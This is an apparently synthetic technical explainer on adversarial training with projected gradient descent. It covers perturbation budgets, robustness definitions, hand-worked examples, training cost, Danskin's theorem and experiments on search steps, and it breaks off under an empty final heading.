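# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: robustness, Lipschitz constraints and computational cost

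## How a training loop searches for inputs that break a constraint

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep its outputs stable under small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it does well on a collection of examples. Before each adjustment, adversarial training searches close to each example for an altered version on which the network does badly, then uses that version in place of the original. Most researchers run the search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the network's error with respect to the input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its current form.

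In image classification, the requirement is that the label stay correct. The same training loop can train for other requirements. A drone controller, for instance, has no labels, but its designers may want its output to change only slowly as the sensor readings change.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit so that the network gives a wrong or forbidden output. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a network classifies as a pig with 91% confidence. After they add a noise pattern multiplied by 0.005, the network classifies the result as an airliner with 99% confidence.

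The noise in that example is deliberately chosen, not random. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of a small image, with weights of equal size, and let each pixel move by up to a small fixed amount. If every pixel moves the full amount in its worst direction, the 784 small effects add up. If the pixels move at random within that limit, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift in the score is about 48 times smaller. A network can therefore look stable under random noise and still be very easy to break.

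In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) compared random changes to images with changes found by searching for violations. They used MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and required that no output of the network change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. An ordinarily trained network met this requirement on 85.64% of randomly altered images but on only 0.49% of images altered by the search.

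The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of a change to the input x, as measured by a norm. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2, is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, lists the maximum norm as the most common choice for attacks and notes that the ℓ1 norm leads to sparse attacks, which alter few coordinates. All inputs within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x. Under the maximum norm this ball is a cube, since each coordinate can change by up to ε independently.

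For images, the ball only roughly approximates the set of pictures that look the same to a person. It leaves out small rotations, which also fool classifiers, and if ε is too large it includes images that nobody could classify. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture uniformly grey. The approximation can be worse outside vision. Flinkow and colleagues note that a ball around the numerical encoding of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence. For controllers, they prefer a box with separate lower and upper bounds for each sensor reading. The search below works on such boxes with almost no change.

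### A minimum over weights of a maximum over inputs

Write θ for the weights, f for the network, x for an input with correct answer y, and J(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average of J small. Adversarial training looks for the θ that makes the average of the *worst nearby* J small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x′, y) ]

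The maximum inside the brackets is the problem of attacking a given network at a given example, and the minimum outside is the problem of training the network. The maximum is taken after the weights θ are chosen, which amounts to assuming that the attacker knows θ completely and fits the attack to it. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this shape back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They stress that if the worst loss in the ball is small enough, no input in the ball fools the network, whatever method an attacker uses.

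That guarantee applies to the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) states that the inner problem has no explicit solution. Training therefore has to approximate the maximum, usually with PGD.

### The search, line by line

One pass of PGD adversarial training, with K search steps of size α and the maximum norm, looks like this:

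```
for each batch of training pairs (x, y):
    x′ = x + noise, uniform in [−ε, ε] for each coordinate
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of J(θ, x′, y) with respect to x′
        x′ = x′ + α · sign(g)
        x′ = x′ clipped to [x − ε, x + ε]
    θ  = θ − (learning rate) · gradient of J(θ, x′, y) with respect to θ
```

The search begins at a random point in the cube instead of at x. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that a network can learn a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training points but steep a short distance away, so the slope at a training point would mislead a search that always started there. In evaluation, researchers often repeat the search from several starting points and keep the worst input found. Each repeat is called a restart. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, since each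 example gets a new starting point on every pass through the data.

**The gradient and its sign.** Each entry of the gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as one input coordinate increases. The search uses only the signs of these entries, which gives the best possible step under the maximum norm if the loss is linear in the input. Moving each coordinate i by ηᵢ then changes the loss by the sum of gᵢ·ηᵢ. With every ηᵢ limited to size α, this sum is at most α times the sum of |gᵢ|, and setting ηᵢ = α·sign(gᵢ) reaches that maximum. Meyer (2017), in *Notes on Maximization of Inner Products over Norm Balls*, works through the same question for linear models. Signs also help where a network is confident. The gradient there can be close to zero, so a raw gradient step would barely change the input, while a signed step moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by exactly α. Mądry and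 colleagues say they chose signs because it makes the step size simpler to set.

A step may carry x′ out of the ball, and the projection then moves it back to the nearest point inside. When the ball is a cube, the projection clips each coordinate separately. For images, a second clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

Each of the K repeats computes a fresh gradient at the new x′, so the direction can change between steps. A search that starts at x can reach the edge of the cube only if K·α is at least ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3 on MNIST.

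**The weight update.** The last line is an ordinary training step with x′ in place of x. It treats x′ as fixed data, although x′ depends on θ through the search. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) also holds the adversarial inputs fixed when it analyses the curvature of the loss. The paper's stated reason is that differentiating through the search would take too much computation. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the search finds the exact maximum of a smooth function, but neither condition holds here.

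The procedure is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because this is treated as descent on the negative of the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step case, which starts at x and takes a single step with α = ε. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), adversarial training began with FGSM, the basic iterative method later repeated the FGSM step several times, and PGD added the random start. The method has changed little since then. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, gives the same update rule and calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

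### Three requirements and their logical order

"Robust" can mean several things, and a search for violations needs to know which one. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, separate the main candidates. Each is a statement about every x′ within ε of a given x:

- **Classification robustness:** the correct class has the highest score at x′.
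- **Standard robustness, with limit δ:** ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. The output moves by at most δ.
- **Lipschitz robustness, with constant L:** ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖. The output moves by at most L times as much as the input.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the Lipschitz inequality holds, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ L·ε, so the standard requirement holds with δ = εL.

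The converse fails because standard robustness sets the same allowance δ at every distance from x, so the output may change by δ even when the input barely changes. For example, with a single input number, the function f(x′) = min(δ, M·|x′ − x|) rises with slope M as x′ moves away from x, then stays flat at δ. Its output never differs from f(x) by more than δ, however large M is. Very close to x, though, the ratio of output change to input change equals M, so the function breaks every Lipschitz constraint with L below M.

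Casadio and colleagues make a stronger claim, that some models satisfy the standard requirement but do not satisfy the Lipschitz one for any L. This is true of functions in general, for example one with a jump at x. However, the most common networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Flinkow and colleagues note that these networks are always Lipschitz-continuous, so some L exists for each of them. But ε and δ do not determine that L, and it may be far too large to be useful.

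The conversion δ = εL also helps check whether a comparison between constraints is fair. Casadio and colleagues set ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10 in their experiments, so their Lipschitz constraint limits the output change to 1, which is ten times stricter than the standard constraint they compare it with. Any advantage that Lipschitz training shows there may come partly from the tighter limit rather than from the form of the constraint.

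Classification robustness differs from both. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a blurry digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the label flips to 9, classification robustness fails, but standard robustness with a moderate δ holds because the output has barely changed. If a small change instead raises the probability to 91%, the label stays the same and classification robustness holds, even though the output has changed a lot.

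If no class score can move by more than δ, the top class cannot change as long as it leads the runner-up by a margin of more than 2δ. A bound on the Lipschitz constant can therefore prove that a label is stable, a connection that the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) draws for the Euclidean norm. The bound cannot prove stability for inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the margin is too small.

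To train for one of these requirements, the loop needs a loss that measures the violation. For a correct label, the ordinary classification loss is enough. For standard robustness, Flinkow and colleagues use max{0, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ − δ}, which is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the violation. Translating the Lipschitz form the same way gives max{0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − L·‖x′ − x‖}. The training objective is then a weighted sum of the ordinary prediction loss at x and the largest violation in the ball, which PGD searches for.

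Unlike the classification loss, these violation losses are flat wherever the requirement holds. A search that starts at x, where the violation is zero, therefore has no slope to follow, and a random start helps only if it lands where the constraint is already broken. The search can get round this by maximising the difference before it is cut off at zero, though even that difference gives no usable direction exactly at x. Maximising the classification loss usually pushes x′ towards the edge of the ball, but the steepest ratio for a Lipschitz constraint may be close to the centre, as it is for the function with slope M above. A network that withstands a search for wrong labels may therefore still have Lipschitz violations that the search did not reach.

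### A worked example

A score with two inputs is enough to follow every step by hand. Let

s = x1 − 2·x2

and let a positive score mean the positive class. The input is (0.5, 0.2), the correct class is positive, and the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the classification is right. The budget is ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, which confines x1 to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 to the range from 0.1 to 0.3. The step size is α = 0.04, and there is no random start.

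Any sensible loss for the positive class rises as the score falls, so it rises when x1 decreases or x2 increases. The sign of its gradient is therefore (−1, +1) at every point.

| Step | x1 | x2 | Score | Output change ÷ input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.12 ÷ 0.04 = 3 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.24 ÷ 0.08 = 3 |
| 3, before clipping | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.26 | outside the budget |
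| 3, after clipping | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3 |

The first step already changes the class. The third takes the input outside the cube, and clipping returns it to the corner (0.4, 0.3), the worst point in the cube. At that corner, the score has changed by 0.3 and the input by 0.1. A Lipschitz constraint with L = 2 allows the score to change by only 0.2, so the search has found a violation. A constraint with L = 3 is met with equality, because the absolute weights sum to 1 + 2 = 3 and no direction changes the score more for the same change in input. The score starts 0.1 above zero, so an input change smaller than 0.1 ÷ 3, about 0.033, cannot change the class.

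The ratio depends on the norm. In Euclidean distance, the corner is 0.141 from the start, and the ratio there is 2.12. The largest Euclidean ratio is √5, about 2.24, and it occurs along the gradient, not along its sign. With L = 2.2 in the Euclidean norm, signed steps from x would miss a violation that plain gradient steps find. An experiment can easily have this mismatch, for example if it searches a cube with signed steps and then measures the ratio in the Euclidean norm.

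FGSM takes one step of size 0.1 in the direction (−1, +1) and reaches the same corner, (0.4, 0.3). Extra steps help only where the loss is curved. The gradient of a linear score has the same sign everywhere, so three small steps lead to the same point as one large step.

Adding one ReLU unit to the score is enough to bend it:

s = x1 − 2·x2 + 5·max(0, x2 − 0.25)

At the starting point the new term is zero, so the score is still 0.1 and the gradient is the same as before. FGSM again jumps to (0.4, 0.3), where the score is now 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.05. This is still positive, so FGSM finds no adversarial example. PGD with steps of 0.04 finds one on its first step, at (0.46, 0.24), where the score is −0.02. Its second step crosses the bend to (0.42, 0.28), and the score rises to 0.01. PGD then recomputes the gradient, and its third step brings x2 back down, ending at (0.40, 0.24) with a score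 of −0.08.

Mądry and colleagues saw this on a larger scale in real networks. For small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear inside the cube that FGSM finds nearly the same inputs as PGD. But for large budgets, the networks they trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

### What the search costs

Ordinary training takes one forward pass per batch, which computes the outputs and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each search step needs its own forward and backward pass because the gradient changes with x′. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts K pairs of passes for a search of K steps and one for the weight update, so K + 1 pairs in total, compared with one in ordinary training. With K = 7, training takes eight times as much work per batch. R restarts would raise the count to R·K + 1. The search adds no computation after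 training, since the finished network makes predictions in the usual way.

Some papers leave out the final pass and give the multiple as the number of steps. *Fast is better than free* (2020), for example, says that training with an N-step search is typically N times slower than standard training.

The factor of K + 1 slightly overstates the computation, because a search step needs the gradient with respect to the input only, while a weight update also needs the gradient with respect to every weight. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that a search step takes about the computation of 2 forward passes and an ordinary training step about 3. By that estimate, plain PGD training takes (2K + 3) ÷ 3 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 7.7 times for K = 10 instead of 11. The paper's own multiple for 10 steps is about 9, because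 it trains with TRADES, a loss that also compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images and so needs more passes in the weight update. For K = 7, the two formulas give 5.7 and 8. Shafahi and colleagues report running times of 5,418 minutes for PGD training and 780 for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9, which falls between the two.

### A lower and an upper limit on the worst-case loss

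In the bent example, the search stopped at a score of −0.08. The true worst point is (0.40, 0.25), at the bend, with a score of −0.10. PGD stepped over this point, and with α = 0.04 it would keep doing so, alternating between x2 = 0.24 and x2 = 0.28. Any x′ that a search returns lies in the ball, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

An upper limit takes a different kind of calculation, one that covers the whole ball at once. The cheapest is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges from layer to layer. In the example x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the term −2·x2 lies between −0.6 and −0.2, and the ReLU term lies between 0 and 0.25. Adding the lowest values gives −0.20, so the score can never fall below that. The bound is safe but too pessimistic, because it combines the −2·x2 of one point (x2 = 0.3) with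 the ReLU output of another (x2 = 0.25 or less). With the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), the three numbers come out as

0.734 (found by search) ≤ 0.744 (true worst case) ≤ 0.798 (interval bound).

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the same chain of inequalities for networks in general. The middle term is impractical to compute exactly because doing so is as hard as verifying the network, an NP-complete problem whose worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size. PGD adversarial training minimises the left-hand term instead, while certified training minimises the right-hand term. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the first as under-approximating the inner maximum and the second as over-approximating it.

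The share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might break more of them. The share proven robust is a lower limit, since a tighter bound might prove more. Inputs that survive the attack but have no proof may or may not be robust.

The gap between the lower and upper limits on worst-case error depends heavily on how the network was trained. The chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains a small MNIST network with 20-step PGD and a budget of 0.1. Under the same attack, its error is 2.8%, against 71% for an ordinarily trained network. The interval bound for the PGD-trained network only guarantees that the error is at most 100%, and it gives a reasonable figure (2.61%) only when the budget is reduced to 0.0001. These two calculations therefore leave the true worst-case error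 at 0.1 anywhere between 2.8% and 100%. The chapter then trains a second network, similar in size, directly on the interval bound. PGD finds errors on 7.79% of the test images and the bound gives a maximum of 9.67%, so the true figure is known to within two percentage points. This network makes more mistakes on unaltered digits than the first (5.15% against 0.85%).

Interval bounds are loose, but even a much stronger verifier can fail to prove that a PGD-trained network is robust. De Palma tested one on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. A network trained with 10-step PGD kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding suite of attacks. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first 500 test images.

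## What theory says about training on an imperfect search

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a 1966 result about the slope of a maximum, to justify training on the input that PGD finds. The theorem requires the exact worst input, which PGD may not find, and even with that input, the weight update can increase the worst-case loss.

### Danskin's theorem

For a single training example, write φ(θ) for the largest loss J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in the ball. The theorem requires that the ball be closed and bounded, that J be differentiable in the weights θ, and that this gradient vary continuously with both θ and x′. Then φ has a slope in every direction h:

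φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst inputs x* of h · ∇θJ(θ, x*, y)

When the weights move a very small distance, only the inputs already tied for the highest loss affect φ, which changes at the rate of whichever of their losses rises fastest. If there is just one worst input, x*, φ is differentiable and its gradient is the ordinary gradient of the loss at x*. The worst input also moves as the weights change, but this has no first-order effect. The usual weight update is then exact gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

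Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst input lowers φ as long as that gradient is not zero, even when several inputs tie for worst. They acknowledge that real networks break the theorem's assumptions, because ReLU and max-pooling units make the loss non-differentiable at some weights and PGD finds local maxima, not global ones. They dismiss the first problem because such weights have measure zero, so training should never land on them.

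### Ties between worst inputs

The corollary is false even for smooth losses. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which stepping against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss φ at every learning rate. The proof sets h = g, where g is the gradient at one worst input, and finds a slope of at least ‖g‖², which is positive, so φ rises along +g. It then wrongly infers that φ falls along −g. That would follow if φ were differentiable, but a maximum over several inputs can rise in both directions.

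In a lecture, Cevher, a co-author of the counterexample, uses the example of maximising θ·δ over δ between −1 and 1, which gives |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ in that range is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the direction −1 raises |θ|, which refutes the corollary. This failure may seem harmless because θ = 0 is already the minimum.

A linear classifier can fail in the same way while improvement is still possible. Suppose the score is w1·x1 + w2·x2, the input is (1, 0), the correct class is positive, and ε = 0.6 in the maximum norm. For positive w1, the lowest score in the cube is 0.4·w1 − 0.6·|w2|. At weights (1, 0), x2 does not affect the score, so every point (0.4, x2′) in the cube has the lowest score, 0.4.

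Suppose the search returns (0.4, −0.6). With the logistic loss, a gradient step adds t times this input to the weights, for some t > 0, so they become (1 + 0.4t, −0.6t). The score at (0.4, −0.6) rises to 0.4 + 0.52t, but the score at the tied input (0.4, 0.6) falls to 0.4 − 0.2t, so the step lowers the worst-case score for every t > 0. Adding t times (0.4, 0), the average of the two inputs, would have raised the worst-case score to 0.4 + 0.16t.

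Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), relies on this kind of averaging. It takes several adversarial examples for the same input and finds the best weighted combination of their gradients, as described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD. The networks in that comparison had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a unit's values using statistics of the batch. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which the authors say current theory cannot explain. Cevher tells students that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

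It is unclear how often ties occur in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at maxima that had very similar losses but were far apart, with directions close to 90° from one another. The researchers found this encouraging because any one of these maxima is about as bad as the others. In the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presents the same kind of measurement as evidence that the best perturbations are typically not unique.

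Near-ties between losses can cause the same trouble as exact ties because real learning rates are not infinitely small, even though Danskin's formula treats only exact ties specially. In the example above, the worst input is unique at weights (1, 0.01), and the lowest score is 0.394. A step of t = 0.01 raises the lowest score to about 0.399, but a step of t = 0.1 moves w2 past zero to −0.05 and reduces the lowest score to 0.386. Training also tends to approach such points, because the term −0.6·|w2| makes the lowest score higher when w2 is closer to zero.

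### Searches that miss the maximum

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) generalizes Danskin's theorem to losses that are not smooth in the weights, which removes the problem with ReLU units. The general version still needs at least one optimal input. The paper shows that if the input is not optimal, the computed gradient can be zero, and training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but that adversarial training generally gives good robustness in practice.

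Mądry and colleagues answer the objection about local maxima by shrinking the set of allowed inputs. Any local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller set S′ around it, so the theorem gives a descent direction for the loss against an adversary confined to S′. If the input found there fools the network, the update at least reduces the loss at that input.

This argument is sound when the maximum is unique within S′, but its conclusion is weak. S′ can be as small as the single point x′, in which case the argument shows only that a small gradient step reduces the loss at the point where the gradient was computed. In the linear example, the score at (0.4, −0.6) improved, but the new worst-case input was elsewhere in the cube. S′ also changes with each update and each random start, so the successive guarantees apply to different problems.

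They also point to experiments in which the loss on PGD examples falls steadily during training. This shows progress against the PGD search, which gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. FGSM training likewise lowers the loss on FGSM examples, yet leaves networks vulnerable to PGD at large perturbation budgets. The case for PGD training therefore depends more on how well the trained networks withstand other attacks than on Danskin's theorem.

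### Measuring how far a search has got

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how close a search is to a maximum. At the current input x′, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the further rise in loss that would be possible within the cube if the loss kept this slope:

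FOSC(x′) = max over z in the cube of (z − x′) · g = ε·‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

FOSC is zero when the gradient vanishes or when x′ is at the corner that the gradient's signs point to. For the linear score s = x1 − 2·x2 from the earlier worked example, with −s as the loss, FOSC is exactly how much further the score can drop. It starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.18, 0.06 and 0 over the three search steps.

In the version with a ReLU unit, FOSC is above zero even at the true worst point, (0.40, 0.25). This point lies on the bend, where the gradient depends on which side is used to compute it. FOSC is 0.10 with the slope on one side and 0.45 with the slope on the other, although the loss cannot rise any further. A value of zero doesn't prove that the search succeeded either, since the search may have reached a poor local maximum or a flat region.

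In practice, FOSC still indicates how strong an attack is. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and grouped its adversarial test images by FOSC. Across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased.

They then tracked FOSC over 120 passes through the training data. It was much lower at pass 10 than at passes 60 and 100, which they interpret as the network overfitting to strong adversarial examples early on. To test this, they used FGSM for the first 20 passes and PGD after that. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Late in training, over 35% of its adversarial examples had a FOSC below 0.1, compared with under 30% for the PGD-only network.

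The proposed schedule starts with a high FOSC target and lowers it linearly to zero. The search for each adversarial example stops once the example meets the current target, so early training uses weaker ones and fewer search steps.

The experiment is better evidence for using a weaker search early in training than for the explanation of why it helps. FOSC is at most 2ε·‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient, so a network with small input gradients early in training will have low FOSC values even if the search is no better. Using a weak search until the end of training risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of resistance to stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues give a convergence guarantee for the whole training procedure with approximate maximisers, but they note that ReLU and max-pooling units violate the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem.

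### Why the adversarial loss is not smooth in the weights

Gradient descent works best when a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the gradient. Liu and colleagues (2020) studied this property for the adversarial loss, which averages φ over the training examples. They assumed that the underlying loss J is smooth in both the weights and the inputs, and obtained the bound

‖gradient at θ₁ − gradient at θ₂‖ ≤ C·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε·D

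where C and D are constants that describe how fast the gradient of J changes with the weights and with the input. The last term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, because two nearly identical networks may have worst inputs on opposite sides of the ball. Liu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial loss is not smooth.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that an upper bound with a leftover constant does not prove that the gradient jumps. Whether it jumps depends on how the worst input moves as the weights change. If that input moves at most in proportion to the change in the weights, the adversarial loss is smooth.

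For linear classifiers, the smoothness of the adversarial loss can be worked out exactly, and it depends on the norm. A Euclidean ball is round, so the worst input moves continuously along its surface as the weights change direction, and the loss is smooth as long as the weights stay away from zero. Under the maximum norm, the worst input is at a corner of the cube. When a weight changes sign, the worst input jumps 2ε along that coordinate to another corner. In the two-weight example, this happens whenever w2 crosses zero. With a Euclidean ball of the same radius, weights (1, 0) would have a single worst input, (0.4, 0), instead of a tie.

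Kanai and colleagues extend the analysis to general models and show that the adversarial loss is locally smooth if the best attack lies strictly inside the ball. If the attack lies on the boundary, the loss is still locally smooth under the Euclidean norm. ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness assumption, so any jumps in the gradient caused by the attack add to those the ReLU units already cause.

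The theory implies that making the loss flatter with respect to the inputs, as Lipschitz constraints aim to do, can make its gradient change faster with the weights. Kanai and colleagues tried to remedy this with EntropySGD, an optimiser that smooths the loss by averaging over nearby weights, and reported faster training and higher robust accuracy.

### Large learning rates

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, a 2026 analysis, "step size" means the learning rate η, which scales the weight updates, not the search step α. Its theorems on linear logistic regression do not involve α because the exact worst input has a formula there. Any difficulty they reveal would therefore remain even with a perfect search.

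In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large learning rate may make the loss oscillate at first, but after some point the loss only falls. Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that a learning rate proportional to the number of steps T reduces the loss at a rate of about 1/T². The 2026 paper proves that no such rate holds uniformly for adversarial training. For any budget below 2 and any sufficiently large T, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps stays above a fixed positive number, whatever the learning rate. The loss on this dataset also rises again infinitely often.

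The dataset is a larger version of the two-weight example. It has a single input with one large coordinate and many coordinates smaller than the budget. The attack can reverse the sign of each small coordinate, so the best weight for each is zero, and gradient descent keeps stepping from one side of zero to the other. Each of these weights adds little to the loss, but the construction uses 16·T⁴ of them. For T = 100, that is 1.6 billion coordinates, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every dataset, but it does not imply that training on images will stall.

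The same paper gives a more positive result for a fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly. At any constant learning rate, the loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, and the weights turn towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. The error in direction shrinks as ln ln t / ln t, a ratio that is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Earlier proofs of this convergence needed learning rates exponentially small in the dimension.

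For neural networks, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* instead reports experiments that track sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, in four types of network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, sharpness usually rises and then hovers around 2/η, the level above which gradient descent on a simple quadratic becomes unstable. In adversarial training, it rises and then drifts downward while oscillating. Small random changes to the inputs did not have this effect, which suggests that choosing the changes adversarially causes it. The paper also proves a similar drop for a toy model with two weights.

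These experiments used gradients over the whole dataset and a squared-error loss, whereas most practitioners use small batches. The sharpness calculation also holds the adversarial inputs fixed, so it leaves out the jumps that Kanai and colleagues describe. A drop in measured sharpness therefore does not show that the worst-case loss has become smoother.

Noisy gradients also make adversarial training harder when batches are small. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues measured larger and more variable gradients than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser. Their alternative optimiser limits how much each example contributes to the batch gradient. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* offers a possible reason for the larger, more variable gradients. In its simplified model, a multi-step attack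 exponentially increases the influence of examples that already have large gradients.

An extreme form of a large outer step is retraining the classifier completely on each new set of adversarial inputs. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between the search and full retraining may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model. That statistical model has a unique stable solution, which is robust, but the alternation can fail to reach it. The result does not apply directly to practical training, which makes only one small weight update after each search.

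### Maximising the loss is not maximising errors

Even a perfect search for the highest loss may miss a misclassification. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It stands in for the error rate, which has no useful gradient. Minimising cross-entropy makes sense because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to having the attacker maximise it, since raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself.

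Cevher illustrates this with four classes, of which the first is correct. One perturbation gives the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), and the network makes a mistake. Another gives (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), and the network is still right. The cross-entropy is 0.71 for the first perturbation and 1.35 for the second, so an attacker who maximises the cross-entropy chooses the second, which causes no mistake.

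The objection applies in full to image classifiers with many classes. It does not apply to two-class problems, because cross-entropy then depends only on the gap between the two scores and always rises as the correct class's score falls relative to the other. It also does not apply to the violation losses for Lipschitz or standard robustness, because these are positive exactly when the network breaks the constraint.

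Robey and colleagues propose an alternative, the best targeted attack (BETA). For each wrong class, BETA searches for the perturbation that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. It keeps the perturbation with the largest difference, and the network trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy. If the searches are exact, BETA finds a misclassification whenever one exists in the ball. The attacker and the trainer now optimise different quantities, hence the "non-zero-sum game" in the paper's title.

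Cevher gives the following CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent. Each cell shows the value at the best point in training and then at the end. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 40-step PGD attack | APGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 → 83.21 | 45.91 → 39.45 | 44.36 → 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 → 85.30 | 45.22 → 45.00 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
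| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 → 81.72 | 49.20 → 48.70 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

BETA's clearest benefit is stability. By the end of training, PGD had lost more than six points against the 40-step attack, a decline known as robust overfitting, while BETA had lost almost nothing. But the two 10-step methods are equally robust against APGD at their best checkpoints, so someone who saves the best PGD network gives up only some clean accuracy. BETA also needs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes. With 10 steps per search, it requires 91 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, compared with 11 for PGD.

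Danskin's theorem does not justify BETA's weight update either. BETA's searches are as inexact as PGD's, and the theorem would not apply even if they were exact. In standard adversarial training, the gradient can treat the worst input as fixed only because the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises. BETA's attack maximises a score difference, while training minimises cross-entropy. The chosen input moves as the weights change, which can change the cross-entropy to first order, and the usual gradient omits that change.

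## Experiments on the number and size of search steps

Theory does not determine the number of search steps K or their size α, so researchers have chosen both by experiment. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. The total length of the steps exceeds ε in both cases, at 0.4 on MNIST and 14/255 on CIFAR-10.

Networks trained on one-step FGSM examples at these budgets had no resistance to PGD and also did poorly on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. FGSM computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal the label, and a network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object.

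### One step from a random start

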